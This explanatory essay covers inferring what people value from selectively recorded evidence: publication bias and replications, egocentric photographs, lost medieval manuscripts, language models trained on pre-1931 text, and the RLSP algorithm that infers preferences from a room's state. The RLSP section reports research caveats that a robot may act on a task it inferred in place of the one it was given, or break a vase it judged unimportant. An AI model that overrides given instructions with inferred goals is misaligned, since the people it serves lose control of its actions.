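Suppose researchers repeat several hundred published experiments. In 300 cases the original result was significant and the replication wasn't, and in 10 cases it was the other way round. Without selection the two groups would have been equal, so a significant result was 30 times as likely to be published. Each group could have started with 500 studies, with journals publishing 60% of the significant originals and 2% of the insignificant ones. Each could also have started with 3,000, with journals publishing 10% and a third of 1%. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so the pairs identify the publication probability $p$ only up to scale.

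The evidence of selection is the shortage of pairs in which the original result was not significant but the replication was. The 300 failed replications would not be evidence of selection on their own. Andrews and Kasy point out that, with no selection at all, the share of significant results that replicate could range from 2.5%, if every true effect is zero, to nearly 100%, if every true effect is large.

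Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, used Andrews and Kasy's model to calculate how often a result exactly on the 5% threshold would be significant again in a replication of the same size. In experimental economics, the rate is about one in four. It would be the same if journals published everything, because editors who look only at the strength of a result treat all results on the threshold alike. They affect how many of these results are published, but not what fraction would be significant again.

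The proof requires that the replication's result doesn't affect whether the pair enters the data. This would fail if researchers published replications only when the results debunked the original. The model's publication ratios also have to be consistent with each other. If significant results are five times as likely to be published as borderline ones, and borderline ones 20 times as likely as clearly insignificant ones, then pairs of significant and clearly insignificant results should give a ratio of 100. Replications often have more participants than the originals, which makes their chance errors smaller and breaks the symmetry even without selection. Andrews and Kasy show how to correct for this.

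### Thirty times as likely

Andrews and Kasy applied the method to two projects that had repeated many experiments and reported all the results. One covered all 18 laboratory experiments of a certain design that two leading economics journals published between 2011 and 2014. In 8 of the 18, the original result was significant and the replication was not. Counting would be unreliable with so few pairs, so Andrews and Kasy assumed a general shape for the distribution of true effects and fitted the model to the data. They estimated that an insignificant result was 2.9% as likely to be published as a significant one, which makes significant results about 34 times as likely to be published. The standard error was 2.8 percentage points, so a rough 95% range for the estimate runs from zero to about 8%. Significant results could therefore be as little as 12 times as likely to be published, and the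 range sets no upper limit.

The other project repeated psychology experiments from 2008, of which 73 suited the method. In 43 of them, the original result was significant but the replication was not. Significant results were over 100 times as likely to be published as results that missed even a looser 10% threshold, and nearly five times as likely as results that met only the looser one.

A reader who knows these ratios can correct the published estimates without knowing the probabilities themselves. Of the 18 economics results, 16 ruled out zero effect before correction and 6 did afterward. In psychology, the number fell from 62 to 28.

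The economics ratio reflects both what journals prefer and how the replication team chose results. The team that repeated the experiments chose the most important significant finding in each paper, so $p$ is the probability that a result was published and then chosen for replication. The team may have passed over several insignificant results in the same paper. In psychology, the teams repeated the last result in each article by default, which gave them less room to favour significant ones.

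### Comparing precise and imprecise studies

Most fields have few replications, but Andrews and Kasy's second method doesn't need them. It uses only published estimates and their standard errors, but makes the stronger assumption that precise and imprecise studies on a topic measure effects of the same size on average. If so, the estimates from imprecise studies should look like those from precise ones with extra noise. If some of the expected results are missing, selective publication is the likely reason.

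For example, suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points. Large trials have a standard error of 0.5, so about 98% of them give a significant result and selection hardly affects their average. Small trials have a standard error of 2, so a reduction must be about 3.9 points to be significant, and only about 17% of these trials should give one that large. If half of the published small trials are significant, the odds of a significant result have risen from 17:83 to 50:50, so significant results were about five times as likely to be published as nonsignificant ones.

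This would be wrong if doctors ran the small trials on very ill patients who responded better to the drug, because those trials would then find larger effects even if journals published all of them. Andrews and Kasy can't rule out such differences, but they compared the two methods on the same experiments. In economics, they estimated that significant results were 34 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones using the replications, and 26 times as likely using the second method. The second method also gave a somewhat lower ratio in psychology. The two methods agree well, given how imprecise the estimates are.

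They then used the second method where there were no replications. From 1,000 estimates in 37 studies of American minimum wages, they found that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. Correcting for this roughly halved the average estimated effect of a 10% rise in the minimum wage, from a 0.4% fall in employment to about 0.2%. They could not establish whether journals and researchers also avoid results that show a significant gain in jobs. In their main estimate, such results were 70% as likely to be published as significant losses, but other versions of the model gave 23% and 117%.

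The 2017 paper also examined 22 estimates of how mass treatment for intestinal worms affects children's weight. Insignificant results appeared to be 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones, with a standard error of 1.9. This estimate is compatible with no selection and with selection in either direction.

Researchers still use the model. *Electricity demand has not become more price-responsive* (2026) uses it as one of several corrections to published estimates of how households and firms respond to electricity prices. The corrected estimates imply that a 10% price rise reduces demand by 0.4% to 2.3% in the short run, much less than the uncorrected average. In simulations, *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) found that correcting for publication bias removed most of the overestimation in predictions of replication results.

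### When published results are not enough

The analysis can go badly wrong without replications. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) tested a standard model that, like Andrews and Kasy's, assumes the publication probability jumps at the significance threshold. The model worked well when the simulated data fitted its assumptions. Schimmack then simulated skewed true effects and a publication probability that rose gradually, and removed half of the insignificant results. The model estimated that insignificant results were 20% more likely to be published than significant ones, and its correction moved the estimated average effect from 0.13 to 0.17, further from the true value of zero.

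Across thousands of simulated conditions, the model's confidence intervals contained the true amount of bias only about half the time. A closely related program that Kasy helped write gave nearly identical results. Schimmack recommends a different method, which he helped develop, but it often failed to detect selection. Andrews and Kasy's proof does not assume a shape for the true effects or for $p$, but their main estimates do because there are too few studies to estimate without one.

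Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, describes a form of selective publication that more data would not reveal. Suppose an editor calculates the probability that each result's true effect is positive, then publishes the study with exactly that probability. Faridani proves that the published results will look just like an honest literature in which every true effect is positive. But if the true effects follow a standard bell curve around zero, a third of the published studies will concern negative effects. Knowing the standard errors may not help either, even when they are unrelated to the true effects. This doesn't contradict Andrews and Kasy's second method, which assumes that publication depends only on the estimate divided by its standard error, but an editor might also consider the standard error separately.

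Replications would show that this editor had been selecting results. In Faridani's example, the published results average 0.8 standard errors above zero. If all the effects were positive and the journal had published everything, replications would also average 0.8. If the editor had chosen which results to publish, replications would average 0.4. The published results are identical in the two cases, so distinguishing the cases requires a second set of results that the editor didn't choose.

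*External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) uses outside evidence to correct estimates from published trials, instead of assuming a particular form of selection. In one simulation, the uncorrected estimate was too high by 0.071, and the corrected one was too low by 0.030.

### Authors, editors and their reasons

The replications show what was published, but not whether authors or editors filtered out the rest. If authors submit everything and editors accept 60% of significant results and 2% of insignificant ones, significant results are 30 times as likely to be published. The ratio is the same if authors submit results at those rates and editors accept everything they receive. Andrews and Kasy say that they do not try to separate the two. A journal's submission records would help, although authors may hold back a paper because they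 expect the editor to reject it.

The ratio is even weaker evidence about motives. An editor may believe that most insignificant results come from badly run experiments. An author who needs publications to get a job may not submit an insignificant result, even while thinking that journals should print it. Or both may simply find positive results more interesting. Any of these could produce a ratio of 30, so even a model that learned the ratio perfectly could not infer from it what members of the profession value, only what they give space to.

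Even an editor who cared only about the public good might be selective. In the 2017 paper, Andrews and Kasy sketch a model in which policymakers have time to read only a few studies. In this model, society does best if journals publish the results that would change policymakers' minds the most, which means favouring surprising ones. At least one explanation for selective publication can therefore be tested by looking at treatments that everyone expects to work. An editor serving the public good should favour insignificant results for these treatments, because they are surprising, while an editor who just likes positive findings would not.

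### What could replicate a photograph?

The same reasoning could work for some photographs. Suppose people post pictures of restaurant dishes, and a researcher goes back to each restaurant, orders the same dish and photographs it however it looks. A kitchen's plates vary from day to day, as experimental results do. If 120 dishes looked beautiful in the posted picture and plain in the researcher's, and 20 looked plain in the posted picture and beautiful in the researcher's, then a beautiful plate was six times as likely to be posted as a plain one. The researcher would not need to know how many plates went unposted. The method would work only if the kitchen were as good as before and the researcher's pictures were as flattering as the diners'.

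A wedding can't be repeated, but an always-on camera could provide a baseline for such events because it also records what the wearer didn't photograph. Andrews and Kasy discuss the equivalent case for research, where unpublished results are available too. Comparing how often each kind of result gets published is then enough to find the publication probabilities themselves as well as their ratios, as it was with the photographs of the album owner's meals and concerts.

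In *Detecting Snap Points in Egocentric Video with a Web Photo Prior*, Xiong and Grauman (2014) looked for "snap points", the video frames that look like photographs somebody meant to take. They used video from four people who each wore a head-mounted camera for three to five hours of ordinary life, and 25 minutes of video from a wheeled robot. Their program compared each frame with 130,000 photographs from the web and scored it highly if it closely resembled the 60 most similar ones. It used features such as blur and whether lines in the scene were level, because Xiong and Grauman wanted to capture how people compose pictures rather than what they photograph.

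To test the program, the researchers asked online workers to imagine a camera that sometimes went off by itself, and to judge which frames its owner had taken on purpose. Five workers judged each frame. They classed 14% of the frames from the human wearers as intentional. Simpler methods, such as looking for sharp images or for people, generally ranked these frames lower than the program did.

But the workers also classed 23% of the robot's frames as intentional, although the robot had not chosen to photograph anything. Their judgments therefore show which frames looked well composed, not which moments a wearer would have wanted to keep. A wearer might, for example, treasure a blurred picture of a child's first steps.

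To learn what the wearers cared about, researchers would need the photographs those people took with their own phones during the same hours. They could then compare the moments people photographed with the ones they didn't, while keeping many other conditions the same, including the light, the place and the company. For instance, they could check whether a father photographs his daughter more often than the other children at the same party.

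The video would still miss some of the moments that matter most to people, because they would take the camera off in bathrooms, at work or when a friend objected. It would also show what was in front of the wearer but not what they noticed. Like a count of tourists' visits, it would record where the wearer went without accounting for why.

For diaries, a researcher could prompt the writer by phone at random times to report what was happening, then check which of those moments reached the diary. But both records would come from the writer, so the comparison would miss anything left out of both. Someone who never mentions quarrels with a brother in the diary may not report them by phone either. Comparing iNaturalist with eBird similarly misses any preference that both groups of users share.

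An always-on camera may also change what people photograph. Someone who knows that the whole party is on video has less reason to take out a phone. Researchers could measure this by having people wear the camera in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the number of photographs they take on their phones in weeks with and without it.

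## Which old books survived, and what models trained on them can tell us

Medieval scribes copied books by hand, and a story was lost for good when its last copy rotted or burned. In *Forgotten Books*, Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022) estimated how many stories were lost this way, using a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have missed.

Researchers counted tales of knights and heroes, such as the romances about King Arthur, in six languages. They treated each tale as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. An ecologist who has seen many species only once has probably missed many more than one who has seen every species ten times. Similarly, if many tales survive in a single manuscript, many others have probably been lost entirely.

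### Estimating how many works are lost

Let $f_1$ be the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript, $f_2$ the number that survive in exactly two, and $f_0$ the number that survive in none. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the estimate is

$$f_0 \geq \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

In English, 69 works survive, 42 of them in one manuscript and 8 in two. The formula gives at least 42² / (2 × 8), or about 110, lost works. So there were once at least 179 works, and at most 39% of them survive.

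To see where the formula comes from, suppose that there were $N$ works, that each left an average of $\lambda$ surviving manuscripts, and that the manuscripts survived independently of one another. The expected numbers of works with no manuscripts, one and two are then $Ne^{-\lambda}$, $N\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $N\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$. Putting the last two into the formula gives the first:

$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{(N\lambda e^{-\lambda})^2}{N\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}} = Ne^{-\lambda}$$

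If 1,000 works had an average of one surviving manuscript each, 368 would have no surviving manuscripts, 368 would have one and 184 would have two. The formula estimates the number of lost works as 368² / (2 × 184), which is 368, the correct number.

Now suppose that bishops burned every copy of 500 more works. These works add nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$, so the estimate stays at 368 even though the true loss is 868. The formula underestimates the loss whenever some works had much worse chances of survival than others, which is why it provides only a minimum. Completely suppressed books, like the funerals where nobody was allowed to take pictures, have a recording probability of zero.

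| | Surviving works | In one manuscript | In two | Share of works surviving (at most) | Share of manuscripts surviving (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
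| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

The last column comes from a further calculation by Kestemont and colleagues. They worked out how many more manuscripts someone would have to find before every lost work turned up, and added that number to the 3,648 that survive, giving an original total of about 40,600.

Historians can partly check the new estimate of 9% against medieval library catalogues by seeing how many of the listed books they can still identify. Studies of the Holy Roman Empire put this share at about 7% for ordinary manuscripts and 20% for expensive ones, which is broadly in line with the new estimate. The check is only partial because the catalogues come from well-protected collections and often omit cheaper books.

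Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, object that the species method treats manuscripts of very different dates as equivalent, although people went on copying and destroying them for hundreds of years. They instead simulated that process. Every three months, each manuscript has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of disappearing. Copying stops after 250 years, and losses continue for another 250. They concluded that up to 60% of French tales of chivalry and 99% of the manuscripts are lost. The species method gives minimum losses of about 46% and 95%, so the two approaches are compatible.

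### Popular books and lucky books

These methods estimate how much is missing, but we can learn very little from them about what people valued. The average $\lambda$ combines how many manuscripts scribes made with how likely each was to survive, and we can't separate the two using the counts alone. If a work survives in forty manuscripts, readers may have loved it, or monasteries that looked after their libraries may have owned the copies.

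*The Tale of Gamelyn*, a Middle English romance, survives in many copies because scribes included it in manuscripts of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*, although Chaucer probably didn't write it. Other texts survive because people reused the parchment. A piece of the Old Norse *Strengleikar* was used to stiffen a bishop's mitre, and bookbinders strengthened the spines of new books with strips of old manuscripts. Printing made many manuscripts seem less worth keeping, but it also created a demand for binding scraps, and this reuse preserved parts of some of them.

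Luck also affects which works survive. In the simplest version of a model like the one Camps and colleagues used, suppose that scribes copy manuscripts at twice the rate at which fire and damp destroy them, and that copying never stops. Half of all works will still die out eventually, usually while only a few copies exist, even though every work is equally popular. Camps and colleagues found signs that more than chance was involved in the French case. Still, the works that survived were often not the ones readers liked best.

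We also can't tell from the table which countries cared most about their stories. Kestemont and colleagues found that Irish and Icelandic manuscripts were spread fairly evenly over the works, whereas French literature had a few works with many manuscripts and many with hardly any. Losing nine manuscripts in ten wipes out more works when many of them started with only two or three copies. French and Icelandic readers could therefore have been equally fond of their books, even though their works survived at very different rates.

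The counts also don't show what the 110 lost English works contained or why they didn't survive. Scribes may have found them dull, or a library may have burned down. Readers in England had many romances in French too, so the English-language figures cover only part of what they read.

### Who could write, and who kept the papers

Survival also depends on power. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot described four points at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide which narratives matter. Some people have much more power than others at each point. A plantation ledger, for example, might record what the owner paid for each enslaved person but not what any of them wanted.

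This makes the probability that something was recorded depend on who the person was, as well as on how much they cared about it. A duke with a mild interest in falconry could leave more pages about it than a weaver left about the chapel she attended all her life. Dividing the number of pages by how often each activity took place would not correct for this, because the duke had a secretary and the weaver may not have been able to write.

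Someone must also decide which records an archive keeps. Archivists call this appraisal, and they have disagreed about who should do it. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson argued in the 1920s that the office that created the records should decide what to destroy, so that archivists would not shape the evidence. In the 1950s, the American archivist Theodore Schellenberg argued that archivists should choose, keeping records that show how an institution worked or that contain useful information about people, places and events.

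The US National Archives might preserve a treaty and throw away a canteen menu. A model could learn from this what archivists expect courts and historians to need, but the missing menu wouldn't show that officials didn't care about food. Kestemont and colleagues point out that the interests of later collectors also affected which medieval books survived, and that in the Romantic period these interests were often tied to national identity. A collection of medieval epics may therefore partly reflect what nineteenth-century patriots wanted from the Middle Ages.

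### A model made from a library

Language models trained only on old text reflect all these choices. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from English texts dating from 1700 to 1913. They collected about 54 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Digitised books from Harvard Library made up 97.7% of the tokens, British Library books 1.7%, parliamentary debates 0.36%, and trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, 0.07%.

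The trials are among the few parts of the collection where servants and shopkeepers speak, but there are about 1,350 tokens from Harvard's books for every token from the court. The developers would have had to repeat the trials about 150 times to make them a tenth of the training text, and even then the model would not have been representative. A maid's words are in the records only because she came into contact with a crime and someone wrote down her testimony. Repeating her words helps only if the maids who never went to court would have said similar things. Using the Instagram users at Kruger to represent everyone else requires the same kind of assumption.

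Converting print to digital text adds another kind of selection. Software that reads scanned pages has trouble with all but the simplest layouts, so it is more likely to garble a crowded handbill than a well-printed sermon. Luo and colleagues also discarded fragments with a high proportion of symbols or capital letters.

They removed library stamps, donors' notes, catalogue numbers, and the prices and publishers' addresses on title pages to keep out modern information. This is sensible if the model should know only what was known in 1913, but it also removes clues about why a book survived, such as its price and who gave it to Harvard.

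Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, Talkie-1930, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, magazines, patents and court decisions as well as books. They chose that date because of American copyright law. Their filter for later material was imperfect, so the model can produce facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Facts that are too recent are fairly easy to notice. A modern attitude from the introduction to a reprinted novel would be much harder to spot, because attitudes are harder to date.

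To make Talkie conversational, its developers first trained it to answer questions using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. An etiquette manual describes how its author thought people should behave, which is not how everyone did behave. The developers then used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge Talkie's answers, and trained it further on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes its behaviour anachronistic. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Each of its training answers could use only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

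A third project, Ranke-4B, is a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. *History LLMs*, by the economic historians Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes the aim as "giving the past a voice". If libraries favoured the same sorts of writer throughout the period, that bias would affect the 1913 and 1946 models alike, so a difference between their answers would be better evidence of changing opinion than either answer would be of opinion at the time. The difference would probably understate the change, because the later model would have been trained on much of the same text as the earlier one.

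### Whether a model of the texts is a model of the people

In 2024, the psychologist Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using language models trained on historical texts as stand-ins for people whom psychologists can no longer question. They hoped such models could reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote those texts.

A simpler approach is to ask an ordinary chatbot to imagine that it is 1914. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried this with passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, choosing subjects that people now understand differently. One was beriberi, a nutritional deficiency that many people then attributed to a fungus. They gave expert readers four answers to each question and asked which came from a real book. The readers chose the genuine passage 56% of the time, when guessing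 would give 25%, the answer from a smaller model with extra training on period passages 30% of the time, and the answer from GPT-4o only 10% of the time.

The researchers tentatively concluded that a reliable simulation may need a model trained on old text from the start. They also found that people are poor judges of whether an answer fits its period. Experts asked whether individual answers were plausible for 1914 found it hard to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be.

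*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a more systematic test, was available by September 2026. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and most specify whose perspective the answer should reflect. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, from the perspective of the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it before Macaulay became involved. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial report that credited Macaulay.

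The example shows the problem with looking for one collective mentality. Basu and the colonial officials were both in print before 1930, and they disagreed. A question put to a model trained on both needs to specify whose opinion it is about. Otherwise, the model may repeat whichever side has more text in the training data.

In the first of two tests, Underwood and colleagues measured how much probability each openly available model gave to genuine passages compared with three to seven wrong answers. Talkie did best overall, but on questions requiring a passage to suit a particular social setting, it gave the highest probability to a genuine answer only 25% of the time.

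Second, they let the models write their own answers. On the questions that called for original writing, Talkie scored 33 and GPT-5.6 scored 72, on a scale where genuine passages average 90. The best present-day models therefore mimic the past better than a model trained almost entirely on old text, although they still tend to exaggerate. They put "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and can make female characters too pious. Such mistakes are particularly misleading for someone interested in values, because they caricature the differences between past and present.

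A perfect score would not show that a model represents the people of the time. The test's answers come from period texts, and the researchers began by drawing books at random from the same Harvard collection that supplied nearly all of TypewriterLM's training text. They then looked for under-represented perspectives and added women's writing, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and works printed in English in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. These additions make the test broader, but whatever kept most people out of print still limits both the test and the training text.

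Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. A model meant to represent random people on the street in 1850 would need a different test, which they think would be very hard to build. They also doubt that modelling a text is the same as modelling its writer's mind.

### Comparing Talkie with old opinion polls

Researchers can compare present-day models with surveys of living people, but there were no comparable polls before Talkie's cutoff. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used the oldest polls they could get. They turned questions on moral issues from two long-running American survey programmes into unfinished sentences that called for a verdict, such as one about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for both of them. Talkie completed each sentence 25 times, and the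 researchers recorded the verdict it gave most often.

Gallup first asked eight of the twelve questions in polls between 1936 and 1969. Talkie's usual answer agreed with the poll majority on five of the eight. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time, so this is hardly any evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. The researchers consider the abortion question a poor match because the poll asked about specific circumstances. Without it, Talkie agrees on five of seven, and coin tosses would do at least that well 23% of the time.

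The comparison isn't strong evidence against Talkie either. The polls came 6 to 39 years after its cutoff, a period that included a depression and a world war. Where Talkie and a poll disagree, Talkie may have misrepresented opinion in 1930, or people may have changed their minds. Yakura and colleagues accept that the comparison doesn't test the model against opinion in its own era.

The study mainly examined how people today react to such a model. In it, 240 people in Britain and the United States rated, from 1 to 7, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Half then predicted Talkie's moral judgments and chatted with it, while the other half did the same with GPT-5.5. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

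The researchers chose the twelve topics because they were contested, and Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on ten. Each participant was tested on only four, drawn at random. Talkie's answers included a defence of spanking and an objection to interracial marriage. Those answers may well resemble what many people thought in 1930, but none of the topics was kindness or honesty. Participants changed their opinion of a whole generation after a session that typically lasted 22 minutes, although the researchers warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in the past believed.

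Yakura and colleagues suggest a better test for individuals, which is to train a model on one person's writings up to a certain date and then see how well it predicts what that person wrote later. This would show whether the model had learned the writer's views, at least the ones the writer was willing to put on paper.

To test a model's account of a whole population, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on what was published, such as referendum results. New York's voters rejected votes for women in 1915 and approved them in 1917. TypewriterLM's training text stops in 1913, so it shouldn't contain either result. Researchers could ask it about women's suffrage from the point of view of a farmer in the north of the state or a factory worker in Manhattan, then compare the answers with the votes in those places. A secret ballot counts a man who never wrote a letter as much as a newspaper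 editor. But only men could vote in either referendum, so the results couldn't show whether the model was right about women's views.

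## A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room

People also leave unwritten evidence of what they want, such as shoes lined up by a front door. Russell counts such arrangements as part of the record. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019).

In the paper's example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase that stands in the way. People seldom mention wishes that their surroundings already satisfy, just as caption writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she might well have knocked it over by now.

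### Working backwards from the room

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It starts with a list of features, such as how many vases are broken and whether Alice is standing on a carpet. A reward function gives each feature a weight, which is positive if Alice wants the feature and negative if she doesn't. The robot must estimate these weights, written $\theta$.

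The robot assumes that Alice is noisily rational, which means that she usually does what serves her best but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In symbols, she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s,\theta)$ proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the reward she can expect from then on. The robot can therefore calculate, for any set of weights $\theta$, how likely Alice was to take a particular series of actions.

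The robot never saw those steps. It sees only the present room, $s_0$, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_{-T}$ is the state of the room $T$ steps ago, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the probability that an action turns one state into the next. The robot then looks for the weights that make the observed state of the room most likely.

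Suppose Alice can reach the door by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. She takes the safe route 99% of the time if she cares about the vase, and half the time if she doesn't. After one trip, an intact vase is about twice as likely if she cares (0.99 against 0.5). After ten trips, it is more than 900 times as likely ($0.99^{10}$ against $0.5^{10}$). The number of trips is a baseline, like the number of meals and concerts in the photograph album.

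### Vases, trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated grid worlds. They chose the features by hand and gave the robot a complete description of how each world worked. The robot acted on a combination of its instructions and the weights it had inferred. They compared it with three other robots: one that followed only its instructions, one that also avoided changing any feature of the world, and one that also avoided actions that would make some situations unreachable.

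| | Instructions only | Avoids changes | Avoids closing off options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instructions | Succeeds | Partly | Partly | Succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
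| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoids changes steps on it at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gives no weight to the train's position, because a preference about it wouldn't help explain the state of the room.

In the apple test, the robot has no instructions. It finds three apple trees and a basket with two apples, and knows the basket used to be empty. It infers that Alice wants apples in the basket and starts picking them. None of the other robots does this. Shah and colleagues are not sure this behavior is desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

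The inferred weights were sometimes wrong even when the robot behaved well. In the vase test, it gave carpets a small positive weight because most routes to the door crossed one. A model could similarly infer from tourists' roadside photographs that they value roads. In the battery test, Alice had put one of her two batteries in the train, which would otherwise have stopped. The robot inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. This did no harm in the test because the only use for a battery was to power the train. In a house with a rubbish bin, a robot with the same weights might throw the batteries away.

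The robot also needs a good estimate of how long Alice has been there. Two apples in a basket are good evidence of interest if she arrived a few minutes ago. When the robot assumed that she had been there for 100 steps, it inferred that she didn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more. By contrast, overestimating the time made the robot more confident that Alice wanted the vase intact.

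### The vase Alice never went near

In the last test, the vase stands far from Alice's shortest route but on the robot's. The robot, which knows where Alice started, gives the vase almost no weight and breaks it on the way to the door.

The robot's inference is sound. Alice would have walked the same way whether she loves the vase or has never noticed it, so an intact vase is equally likely in either case. The likelihood ratio, which was 2 after one trip past a nearby vase, is 1 here and would still be 1 after a thousand trips. The funerals without cameras were uninformative for the same reason.

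A robot makes a mistake if it treats a lack of evidence that Alice cares about something as evidence that she doesn't. Robots that avoid changes or keep options open leave the vase alone without having learned anything about Alice. They would leave a pile of rubbish alone too, and their caution also stops them from picking apples. When the room holds no evidence either way, the robot's behaviour depends on the default its designers chose.

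RLSP did avoid the vase when the researchers withheld Alice's starting point and had the robot treat every possible start as equally likely, because some of those starts would have taken her past the vase. In the invented example, if there is an even chance that she started somewhere with a route through the vase, the probability that it is intact is 0.995 if she cares about it and 0.75 if she doesn't, so the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.3. For the vase that really was in her way, the same uncertainty lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.3, and Shah and colleagues found that the robot put a smaller penalty on breaking that one.

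The paper calls the improvement counterintuitive because the robot did better with less information. But Alice actually started in the far corner, so the robot was giving her credit for avoiding a vase she never had a chance to break. It would have reached the same conclusion if she had hated the vase but never gone near it.

The algorithm would miss some of the things people most want. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone wants it there, but nobody arranged it, so a robot that looks for signs of human effort would not infer that people care about it.

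### Larger worlds and real homes

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum with simulation. Their program, Deep RLSP, trains neural networks to infer what came just before a situation, and uses them to simulate backwards from the present. It then simulates forwards from the inferred starting point, assuming the person acts on its current estimate of what they want. If the vase is intact in the backward run but broken in the forward run, the program lowers the reward for a broken vase. It repeats this until the two runs agree.

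The researchers tested Deep RLSP on bodies in a physics simulator. They first trained a two-legged "cheetah" to run backwards, and it scored 13,361. From a single snapshot of that cheetah running, Deep RLSP learned to run backwards with an average score of 5,730. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for staying similar to the snapshot, scored 12,443. Simulating the past was more useful for harder skills. From one snapshot, Deep RLSP learned fairly well to balance the cheetah on its front leg, which the simpler method could not do.

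These snapshots included the speed of every joint, so they contained more information about the recent past than a still picture would. A living room has no equivalent of those speeds. Lindner and colleagues also mention Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how tidy he would like the room. Their method also assumes that one person shaped the scene, but a shared flat reflects several people's wishes. If one tenant likes the heating at 16 degrees and another at 22, a thermostat set to 19 may not show what either of them wants.

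Later work on tidying robots uses more than a single observation of a room. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces a test in which a robot has to put objects away as a particular user would, using the room's present state and earlier observations of that user arranging things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind where people put household objects: practicality, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. Someone may keep the coffee by the kettle for any of these reasons, and a robot that guessed the wrong one might put the tea in the wrong place.

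### Taking a photograph as a choice

A tidy room and a photograph can both be treated as the result of a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the same is true of many kinds of behaviour, including giving a robot instructions and switching it off. To interpret a behaviour, a robot needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have led to. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the reward from what option $c$ leads to, the person chooses $c$ with probability

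$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake.

At a concert, the album's owner could either take a picture or not, so the formula implies that the logarithm of the odds of taking one equals $\beta$ times the difference in reward. The owner photographed 80% of concerts, so the odds were 4 to 1 and the logarithm is 1.4. The owner photographed 5% of meals, which gives −2.9. These values don't show how strong the preferences are, because $\beta$ is unknown. A careful person with a mild wish for concert pictures and a careless person with a strong one could both photograph 80% of concerts.

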